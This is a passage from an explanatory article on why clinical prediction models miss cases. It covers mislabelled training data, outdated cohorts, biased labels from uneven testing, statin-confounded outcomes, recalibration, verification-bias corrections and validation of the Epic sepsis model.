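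Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, found that the documentation has had the chest-pain codes backwards since at least 1990. Code 4, labelled "asymptomatic", marks patients with typical angina, the chest pain most characteristic of heart disease. Code 1, labelled "typical angina", marks patients with no chest pain. Pattabhi checked this by refitting a model from the 1986 study, and its weights matched the published ones only when the codes were reversed. Records from the collection's other three sites, in Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, also support the finding, since 93% to 96% of the patients coded 4 there had all three classic features of angina.

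The error went unnoticed partly because it hardly affects test scores. A model learns that code 4 means high risk whatever that code is called, and logistic regression makes identical predictions either way. Also, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, published experiments used only 14 of the 76 recorded variables. Researchers left out the detailed angina questions.

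The error could be serious in a clinic. Suppose a nurse records typical angina and the software, following the documentation, sends the model code 1. Each step in the code changes the refitted model's log-odds by 1.10, so a three-step error divides the odds by about 27. A patient with a true risk of 70% would get an estimate of 8%. The error affects language models that read the labels as words even in testing. When Pattabhi gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, its AUC was 0.79 with the corrected labels and 0.46 with the documented ones.

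Pattabhi also audited 124 papers that interpreted models of these data. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, classified what each paper claimed, and Pattabhi reviewed the classifications. None of the papers reported the reversal. Of the 32 that reported whether a type of chest pain was linked to higher or lower risk, 25 had the direction wrong, and some gave a medical explanation for why patients without pain were at higher risk. The sample came from a search that required the word "asymptomatic", so the error is probably less common in the wider literature.

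Intensive-care research depends on a few public datasets too. MIMIC-III covers 53,423 stays at one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012, and eICU covers about 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Pias and colleagues used these two datasets for their generated-patient tests. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,307 clinical studies that used open intensive-care data up to August 2022. Of these, 905 (69%) used MIMIC-III and 196 (15%) used eICU. About three-quarters of the studies dated from 2020 or later.

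Researchers are still building models on these records. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, used MIMIC-III, whose newest patients dated from 14 years earlier. *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* used a newer release, MIMIC-IV, covering 2008 to 2019, and then tested its model on MIMIC-III as a check across time. This check runs backwards, from newer data to older. The two datasets also come from the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so some patients may be in both. MIMIC-IV now extends to 2022, according to *An interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury*.

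Convenience probably explains much of this reliance. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted 23,005 papers published in 2025 that used nine open health datasets, including MIMIC. That was three times the 2022 total, and the researchers suspect that paper mills, which mass-produce articles, account for part of the growth. The intensive-care patients in MIMIC do not resemble people at a routine check-up, so a clinic should not accept a check-up tool on the basis of such data, however recent the data are.

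### From Framingham to PREVENT

The American heart-risk equations show how the data behind a prognostic model can become dated. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with 5,209 adults, nearly all of them white, in one Massachusetts town. American guidelines relied on scores from Framingham until 2013, when the Pooled Cohort Equations replaced them. The new equations used data from Framingham and three other long-running studies, covering 24,626 people, about 17% of them Black. Most had joined by the early 1990s, when few people took statins and more smoked than now.

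Heart attacks and strokes then became less common, and the equations predicted too many. Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, put the average overestimate at about 20%. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found a much larger overestimate, although part of it may be because participants started statins during the study.

*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) used far more people and more recent data than the older formula. It fitted the equations to 3.3 million adults and tested them on another 3.3 million, with data from 1992 to 2017. The equations add kidney function and leave out race. Yet PREVENT and the older formula ranked people equally well in the Saldivar Murphy comparison. Old data had distorted the size of the predicted risks much more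 than the ranking of patients.

Correcting predicted risk levels still changes who gets treated. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of switching to PREVENT while keeping the old thresholds. About 14.3 million fewer American adults would take or qualify for statins, and 2.6 million fewer would take or qualify for blood pressure drugs. The change would affect twice as many men as women, and a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. Almost nobody would move to a higher risk category. They projected 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or roughly one for every 150 people losing eligibility.

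These extra events would occur even though the new risk estimates are more accurate. The old equations overestimated risk, which in effect lowered the treatment threshold below the one the guideline stated, and some of the additional people treated benefited. The guideline writers responded by lowering the thresholds. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT and recommends drugs for people with a reading of 130/80 or more if their ten-year risk is at least 7.5%, down from 10% on the older equations. The 2026 cholesterol guideline lowered the statin threshold to 5%, so the projected losses are too high for current practice.

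A ten-year forecast cannot be based only on recent patients, because it requires ten years of follow-up for at least some patients. Developers can use recent events to update the overall level of risk, which reduces the lag in the data but cannot remove it.

### Groups the model misses more often

A model's average predicted risk can be correct even if the model underestimates risk in one group and overestimates it in another. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the networks labelled a sick patient's image as having no finding. This error was generally more common for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, and rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups.

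Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the comparison couldn't show what caused the gaps, because the groups differed in age, in how common each disease was and possibly in how accurate their labels were.

A model can miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another solely because the groups have different rates of disease. Suppose everyone has a true risk of either 2% or 10%, the model predicts it perfectly, and the clinic flags anyone above 5%. The clinic would miss 17% of cases in a group where half the people are at 10%, and 64% in a group where only a tenth are. An audit should therefore compare calibration within each group as well as miss rates. If the predicted risks are accurate but the miss rates are still unacceptable, the clinic needs better predictors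 or a lower threshold.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. These models also underdiagnosed marginalised groups, with some of the highest rates among Black women, and the gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists who read the same images. This is a reason to test check-up models in each group too, since a diabetes score, for example, uses different data and may have different gaps.

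### Should race be an input?

PREVENT leaves race out, while QRISK3 includes ethnicity. The choice affects who is missed, and researchers disagree about it.

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that race is a poor stand-in for biology and that adjusting for it can steer care away from Black patients. A formula that adjusts for race may also treat the effects of poverty or poor access to care as a fixed property of a group. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the Pooled Cohort Equations gave a third of Black adults risk estimates either below 70% or above 250% of those for white adults with identical risk factors. The separate equations for Black patients were based on data from only about 4,300 people, so the small sample probably caused some of these differences.

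The opposing argument is that leaving race out can cause misses. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without race. The model without race missed about 12% of recurrences in Hispanic patients and 3% in white patients, while the model with race missed about 9% and 8%. The gap narrowed mostly because the model with race missed more white patients, and the numbers were small, which both weaken this support. Shropshire's rule for diabetes tests is a simpler example. It uses a lower body mass index threshold for people of Asian ethnicity, 27.5 instead of 30, because they tend to develop diabetes at a lower weight, and a single threshold of 30 would miss more of them.

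Much of the disagreement is about whether other measurements can account for the differences between groups. PREVENT has an optional input for neighbourhood deprivation, which may capture some of the information that race provided. But the larger underestimates for Black patients cited in *The coverage gap in PREVENT* suggest that it doesn't capture all of it. Clinics should record race and ethnicity for audits even if the formula doesn't use them, because otherwise nobody can tell which groups' risk the model underestimates.

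### How recalibration works

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's predictions to fit local patients. For a diabetes score, the steps are as follows.

1. Calculate the score for a sample of local patients and give all of them the blood test, including those below the threshold.
2. Convert each predicted risk p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A risk of 4.3% becomes −3.09.
3. Find the number a for which "new log-odds = a + old log-odds" predicts as many cases as the blood tests found. A model that understates everyone's odds threefold needs an a of ln(3), or 1.10. The patient at −3.09 moves to −1.99, which is a risk of 12%.
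4. If high risks are too high and low risks too low, or the reverse, fit "new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds" instead. A b below 1 pulls the predictions closer together.
5. Check the new risks in patients who were not part of the sample, overall and in each important group.

The third step needs few patients. With 1,000 check-ups and 40 cases, the 95% interval for the correction to the odds extends a factor of about 1.4 either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to detect a threefold error but not a 20% one. The clinic must repeat the exercise from time to time because its patients keep changing after launch.

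Recalibration can correct risks that are too high or too low overall. It cannot improve the ranking, because patients stay in the same order when b is positive. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives 2,000 people a risk of 4.5%, but the true risk is 2% for half of them and 7% for the other half. The model predicts 90 cases and 90 occur, so recalibration would change nothing, yet at a 5% threshold the clinic misses all 70 cases in the higher-risk group. Adjusting the score alone cannot fix this, because people with the same score would still get the same risk.

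A separate correction for each group would work here if the clinic records each patient's group and has enough cases in each. The clinic can't estimate a correction for a group missing from its local sample. Input errors, such as the reversed chest-pain codes, have to be fixed in the input data.

### What a dataset description should record

A clinic can't tell whether any of this applies unless the developer describes the training data in enough detail. The Pima and Cleveland files show what goes wrong without that detail.

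| What to record | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first and last measurements and the end of follow-up | The Pima file gives only the date the repository received it, 9 May 1990 |
| Who was eligible, and who was left out and why | The Pima file mentions "several constraints" but lists only sex, age and heritage |
| How cases were identified, and their share of the data | Papers present a forecast of diabetes within five years as a test for diabetes now |
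| The unit, method and code for each measurement, and how missing values appear | Researchers disagree about whether the Pima zeros are real, and the Cleveland chest-pain labels are reversed |
| Treatment before and during follow-up | A model may mistake the effect of good care for low risk |
| Numbers of patients and positive cases by age, sex and ethnic group | Nobody can see which groups have too few cases |
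| Every change made to a copy | A popular Kaggle version of the Cleveland data has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients |

The copied rows in that last example can inflate test scores in the same way as resampling before the data are split. The description should also state what the participants agreed to. Radin recounts how data collected from the Akimel O'odham for diabetes research were later used to test algorithms unrelated to the disease.

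## How can misses be counted when the records missed them too?

Local recalibration works because the clinic gives the blood test to people below the threshold as well as above it. Routine medical records rarely include test results from both groups. They show disease in the people a doctor decided to test, and developers usually count everyone else as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of people who get tested.

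The model then learns to repeat the doctors' misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 thin adults have diabetes, but doctors test only 100 of the 1,000 and find two of the cases. The recorded rate is 0.2% but the true rate is 2%, and a model fitted to these records will give thin adults a risk of about 0.2%. If the developer tests the model on other records from the same clinics and it doesn't flag a thin man with undiagnosed diabetes, that counts as a correct result. A clinic that follows the model will test even fewer thin people, so its next records will contain fewer of their cases.

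Records can miss a large share of cases. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, cite evidence that American insurance claims identify only 50% to 65% of the cases that in-person assessments find. In the hospital records they studied, 4.3% of white patients and 5.8% of African American patients had a diagnosis, while population studies suggest rates of 10% and 18.6%.

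### Testing one in ten of the unflagged

In the earlier example, the diabetes score flags 320 of the 400 cases among 10,000 adults. Suppose everyone it flags has a blood test, but only 10% of the others do.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 720 | 6,552 |

The tests find about eight of the 80 missed cases, so sensitivity appears to be 320/328, or 98%, when it is really 80%. Statisticians call this problem partial verification because only some patients get the reference standard, the test that decides who truly has the disease. If the developer leaves out the untested patients, specificity also appears to be 720/3,120, or 23%, when it is really 75%.

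The usual correction weights each tested patient by one divided by the chance of being tested. A person below the threshold had a one in ten chance, so each of them stands for ten people:

estimated misses = 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80

corrected sensitivity = 320 ÷ (320 + 80) = 80%

This correction works only if the decision to test depends solely on the recorded data used in the weights. Suppose doctors tend to test unflagged patients who complain of thirst, but nobody records the thirst. The same 728 tests might then find 24 cases, and the correction would give 240 misses and a sensitivity of 57%. If instead the people who came forward were unusually healthy and the tests found only two cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 94%.

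Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that the data cannot confirm this assumption. The correction also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a test, which researchers can partly check. Shropshire's rule for diabetes tests would fail that check because it excludes some people, and weights can't make up for their absence.

Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected sensitivity is unstable if the tests find few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that looks normal in 400 of 500 people, where 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the biopsies find cancer, 77% if two do, and 100% if none do. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test.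 The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected AUC ranged from about 0.58 to 0.86, roughly the spread expected from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

The clinic has the same difficulty. With eight cases among 728 tests, the 95% interval for the score's sensitivity runs from about 67% to 90%. Newer statistical methods don't help much. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) found that their two new corrections performed about as well as the established ones, and all of them rely on the same assumption about who gets tested. Testing more people below the threshold would help the clinic more.

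### When doctors know more than the model

A developer could instead train only on tested patients, which avoids calling anyone healthy without evidence, but this can be worse. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three neural networks on ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart arteries. The networks predicted who would have an artery opened or bypassed, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. The researchers then applied the same networks to patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

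The proposed explanation is that a patient with a normal ECG usually has catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with a high rate of disease, and a network given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning. Most untested patients with normal ECGs had no such signs, so the warning is false for them. In simulations, weighting patients by everything the doctors knew prevented the reversal, but weighting them by their ECGs alone did not.

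The evidence from real patients is less clear than the simulations. The outcome for untested patients was a cardiac event, which can have causes other than a missed blockage. The most striking result came from a model trained in Chongqing to recognise unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG normal. Among untested patients, it tended to score those who had cardiac events lower than those who did not (AUC 0.31). Nearly a quarter of the Chongqing patients without unstable angina had had heart attacks, so the model may simply have learned that angina patients' ECGs look healthier than those of heart attack patients.

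A diabetes score could go wrong in the same way as in the simulations. If doctors test heavy patients routinely but thin patients only when they have symptoms, perhaps half of the tested thin patients will have diabetes, compared with 8% of the tested heavy patients. A model trained only on tested patients would rank thin people as higher risk and could miss many heavy people with the disease.

Two other approaches treat untested patients' disease status as unknown. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use a disease's known prevalence to limit the possible risk among untested patients. In the clinic example, a survey prevalence of 4% implies 400 cases. Doctors have found 328, so 72 remain among the 6,552 untested people, and the score's sensitivity is 320/400, or 80%. This estimate depends heavily on whether the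 survey describes the clinic's patients. At a prevalence of 5%, the same records would imply a sensitivity of 64%. Prevalence doesn't show which people have the disease, so Balachandar and colleagues also assume that doctors depart from testing by risk only because of a limited set of known patient characteristics.

Tran and colleagues' method compares undiagnosed patients with diagnosed Alzheimer's patients. It labels the least similar as healthy and the most similar as probable cases, adding probable cases until each ethnic group reaches its expected prevalence. The model trained on these labels found 77% to 81% of cases, compared with 39% to 53% for models that counted every undiagnosed patient as healthy. However, the researchers used related diagnoses and prescriptions to identify undiagnosed cases in the test data, so a patient whose memory problems no doctor had noticed would still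 count as healthy. The model also classed about 19% of white patients as having Alzheimer's, nearly double the population estimate. In three of the four ethnic groups, the patients it flagged had higher genetic risk scores, which offers some independent support because these scores don't depend on who gets tested.

### Unequal testing and the wrong outcome

Records can miss a larger share of cases in some groups than in others. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of doctors being more likely to test people with obesity for diabetes, which would make the link between obesity and diabetes look stronger than it is.

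Measured differences in testing between ethnic groups can be small. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and white emergency patients at two American hospitals by age, sex, complaint and urgency. In Boston, 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, while 17.2% of white patients and 19.3% of Black patients had a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. Gaps this small would probably distort a model only slightly, although the researchers argue that they could matter across the many diagnoses that depend on laboratory results. Matching by urgency could hide some bias if nurses judge urgency differently for Black and white patients, but the results were similar without it.

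Choosing the wrong outcome can do far more damage than uneven testing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard example, a commercial tool that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's health-care costs. This seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more to treat, and the insurance data already included costs.

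The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to care. The tool therefore rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients, even though it did not use race as an input.

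To estimate how many Black patients the tool had missed, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The real gap could be larger, because the count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records and leaves out undiagnosed disease.

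An ordinary validation would not have found the fault, because the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the predicted outcome from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. In the manufacturer's national data, this reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

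A check-up tool has the same problem if its developer treats "doctor diagnosed diabetes" as "has diabetes". Using billing codes as a label for sepsis raises similar doubts. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends asking how each diagnosis got into the data, including who was tested, who was referred and which groups were more likely to have missing or wrong codes.

### Heart attacks that statins prevented

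Even complete records can understate risk if treatment lowered it, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Suppose 1,000 people, like the 48-year-old man at the start, would have an 11% risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years without a statin, but 600 of them take one and it cuts their risk by a quarter. About 44 of the 400 untreated people and 50 of the treated people will have an event, or 9.4% overall. A model fitted to these records would put everyone like them below the English threshold of 10%. A clinic using the model would not routinely offer the next such patient a statin, even though statins had lowered the recorded rate.

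Treatment also distorts the tool's measured accuracy. A man who was flagged, took a statin and stayed well counts as a false alarm, although the statin may have prevented a heart attack.

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it. Developers can estimate this risk in several ways, but each relies on an assumption that they can't fully test with the data.

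Researchers can exclude people who already take statins when the records begin. This doesn't account for people who start taking them later, and those who remain may differ from those excluded.

They can also stop following patients when they start a statin and give more weight to similar patients who stay untreated. In the example, each of the 400 untreated people would stand for 2.5 people, so their 44 events would count as 110, the correct 11%. As with partial verification, the records must contain every reason for treatment that also affects risk, and every kind of patient must sometimes go untreated. If doctors had prescribed statins to people with a worrying family history that nobody recorded, the untreated group would be healthier than it looked and the estimate would be too low. Researchers could instead include statin use as a model input and set it to "no" for each prediction,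 but this needs much the same assumption.

Another option is to add back the drug's effect as measured in trials. Dividing the 8.25% risk among treated people by 0.75 gives an untreated risk of 11%. This assumes that the drug works as well in these patients as in the trials, and that the people with prescriptions took their tablets. For statins, this is probably the easiest assumption to defend, because the estimated effect comes from randomised trials.

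Sometimes nobody can observe or calculate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied neurological patients, where treatment decisions determined whose recovery anyone could observe. It used standard measures for patients with known outcomes and experts' guesses for the rest. Keeping the two results separate is sensible because a model that agrees with the experts may only share their mistakes.

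### Finding out who was ill

The most direct way to find missed cases is to test everyone in a sample. *Modeling health risks using neural network ensembles* used an American health survey that included medical examinations, so the researchers could count people whose disease no doctor had diagnosed. Their diabetes model found 68% of all cases and 64% of undiagnosed cases. Their high blood pressure model found 62% of all cases but only 50% of undiagnosed cases, which implies that it found about 68% of diagnosed cases. A developer who tested this second model only on diagnosed patients would have estimated that it missed about a third of cases, but it missed half of the undiagnosed cases, which are the ones a check-up is meant to find.

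A clinic can do the same with a random sample of the people below its threshold. Random selection makes the assumption behind the weights hold, provided few people decline the test. The testing is expensive because misses are rare. In the diabetes example, the clinic would need about 91 tests to find each missed case. To estimate its own sensitivity to within about five percentage points, it would need to test roughly a third of the unflagged group, or 2,500 people. A smaller sample can still reveal a serious fault. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests obtaining the true outcome for a subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train a model.

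The reference test can be wrong. *Long‐Term Health Outcomes in Individuals With Confirmed Versus Unconfirmed Undiagnosed Diabetes* cites a British study in which only about half of people with a single abnormal glucose result, either fasting or two hours after a glucose drink, later met the HbA1c criteria for diabetes, compared with nearly all of those with both. If a clinic relies on one test, some of the missed cases it counts will therefore be people who would not have had a confirmed diagnosis. Requiring two abnormal results avoids many of these errors but leaves fewer cases from which to estimate sensitivity.

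Linking patients to disease registries or hospital records costs much less per person and can cover everyone, but it finds only disease that somebody has diagnosed and recorded. *Why NHS hospital co-morbidity research may be wrong* compared hospital codes with HbA1c results in people with cancer. Among patients with diabetes, the share who could be identified only from their test results was markedly larger in the area where the hospital trust handled the blood tests. Registries are more useful for diseases that eventually force patients to see a doctor, as most cancers do.

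Researchers can follow patients for years instead of giving them all a reference test. Screening programmes do this when they count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening round. Researchers often combine follow-up with a better test for some patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, the reference test, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. A small clot that dissolved by itself would have counted as a miss in a patient who had angiography, but as a correct result in one who was only followed up. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones tends to make both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

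| Way of finding true status | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test a random sample of unflagged people | Many tests for each missed case | People who decline may differ, and a single test can be wrong |
| Link to registries or hospital records | Low once the data agreements are in place | Undiagnosed people count as healthy |
| Follow patients for years | Slow, and some patients move away | Silent disease counts as healthy, new disease can look like a miss, and treatment prevents some events |

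Testing a random sample is worth the expense for a diabetes score because the blood test is cheap and does little harm. A ten-year heart risk score has no equivalent test, so its developers need to find the events through linked hospital and death records and adjust for patients who started statins during the ten years.

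## How should a tool be validated before use?

Developers or clinics can count a model's misses once they can find out which patients were ill. The count depends heavily on whom they test. They can test the model on the patients who supplied the training data, on later patients from the same place, or on patients from somewhere else. A clinic can also run the model silently on its own patients, so that the software scores everyone but nobody sees the scores.

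| Test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the development data | Overfitting | Errors that run through all the data, such as wrong labels |
| A later period at the same place | Changes in patients, treatment or coding | Dependence on local habits and equipment |
| Other places | Dependence on the original patients and record-keeping | Problems with the clinic's live data, or at places outside the study |
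| A silent run | Inputs that arrive late, in the wrong unit or not at all, and too many alerts | Whether staff will act on the scores |

Resampling here means reusing patients for testing, not balancing the classes. In ten-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the patients into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Bootstrapping draws a new dataset at random from the original, with some patients appearing more than once, refits the model to it, and measures how much worse the refitted model does on the original patients than on the redrawn dataset. Neither method needs new patients, and both make good use of a small dataset. But if the records count undiagnosed patients as healthy, the training and test data contain the same error, so neither method will reveal it.

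External validation means applying a finished model, without refitting it, to new patients. Riley and colleagues give it two purposes, checking that the model works again in similar patients and checking that it still works in a different population or setting. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) reports a check of the second kind on a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The network had an AUC of 0.84 on held-out patients from the American MIMIC-IV data, but only 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the Berlin data had no laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

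*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of a commercial sepsis model. The researchers trained the model on early 2023 records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. From March to August 2024, the software scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes and stored the results where no clinician saw them. The study covered 198,494 hospital visits.

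Keeping the scores hidden matters because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, could not test the same model with its scores hidden because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that led a doctor to order both could make a false alarm count as a correct prediction. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals adopted the model, which suggests that this effect was small.

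A clinic could test a diabetes score by running it for a few months without showing clinicians the results, and giving everyone the blood test to find the cases it missed. A similar run of a ten-year heart risk score can check its inputs and the share of people it flags, but not its misses, because the outcomes can take ten years to appear. To count those misses, the developer needs old records of patients whose outcomes are known, and must give the model only what was in the records on the day of the check-up.

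### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals used Epic Systems' electronic records software in 2021. In 2018, Epic released a sepsis model, a logistic regression that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100. Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters, which took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In internal documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

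Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC was 0.63. The hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The published figures imply these counts of hospitalisations.

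| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its negative predictive value was still 95%, because only 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the 843 cases the model identified. They had not done so in the other 183, so the hospital would have had about 38 alerts for each case in which the model might have sped up treatment.

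In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before use. It also said their threshold was low and suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. The low threshold doesn't explain the missed cases, because a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

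Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If the alerts had led to earlier treatment for all 183, using the model would have been better than not using it for a hospital that considered late treatment more than about 37 times as bad as an unnecessary alert. That ratio is plausible for sepsis, but the calculation assumes that staff would have kept responding to alerts when seven out of eight were wrong.

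Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, did not consider Epic's analysis wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, because billing varies between hospitals and clinicians miss some cases. He said the model had therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised. The Michigan definition also used diagnosis codes for some cases, but it required abnormal clinical signs as well.

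The model performed similarly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so even the highest was below Epic's range. The pooled figure gives Michigan too much weight, because the other two studies both used Michigan patients from overlapping dates. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

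### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, like XGBoost, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested locally retrained versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each health system to detect 60% of the sepsis cases that had a usable score.

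| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At all four, the new version outperformed the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to a question about the pooled results by pointing to this study and noting that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models. The reply is fair, but Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

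A hospital that copies its threshold from another hospital may miss many cases. Emory's threshold of 37 would detect fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14.

The last row of the table also matters for missed detections. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. Doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of them, but a hospital that expected the software to detect 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating its sensitivity.

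### Predictions that come too late

An alert can prevent a missed detection only if it arrives before the doctor has acted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from alerts that were too late to help. For each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the model's highest score up to each of three moments.

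| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A developer who counted every score would therefore report a sensitivity of 79% for a model that identified only 20% of cases before doctors suspected sepsis.

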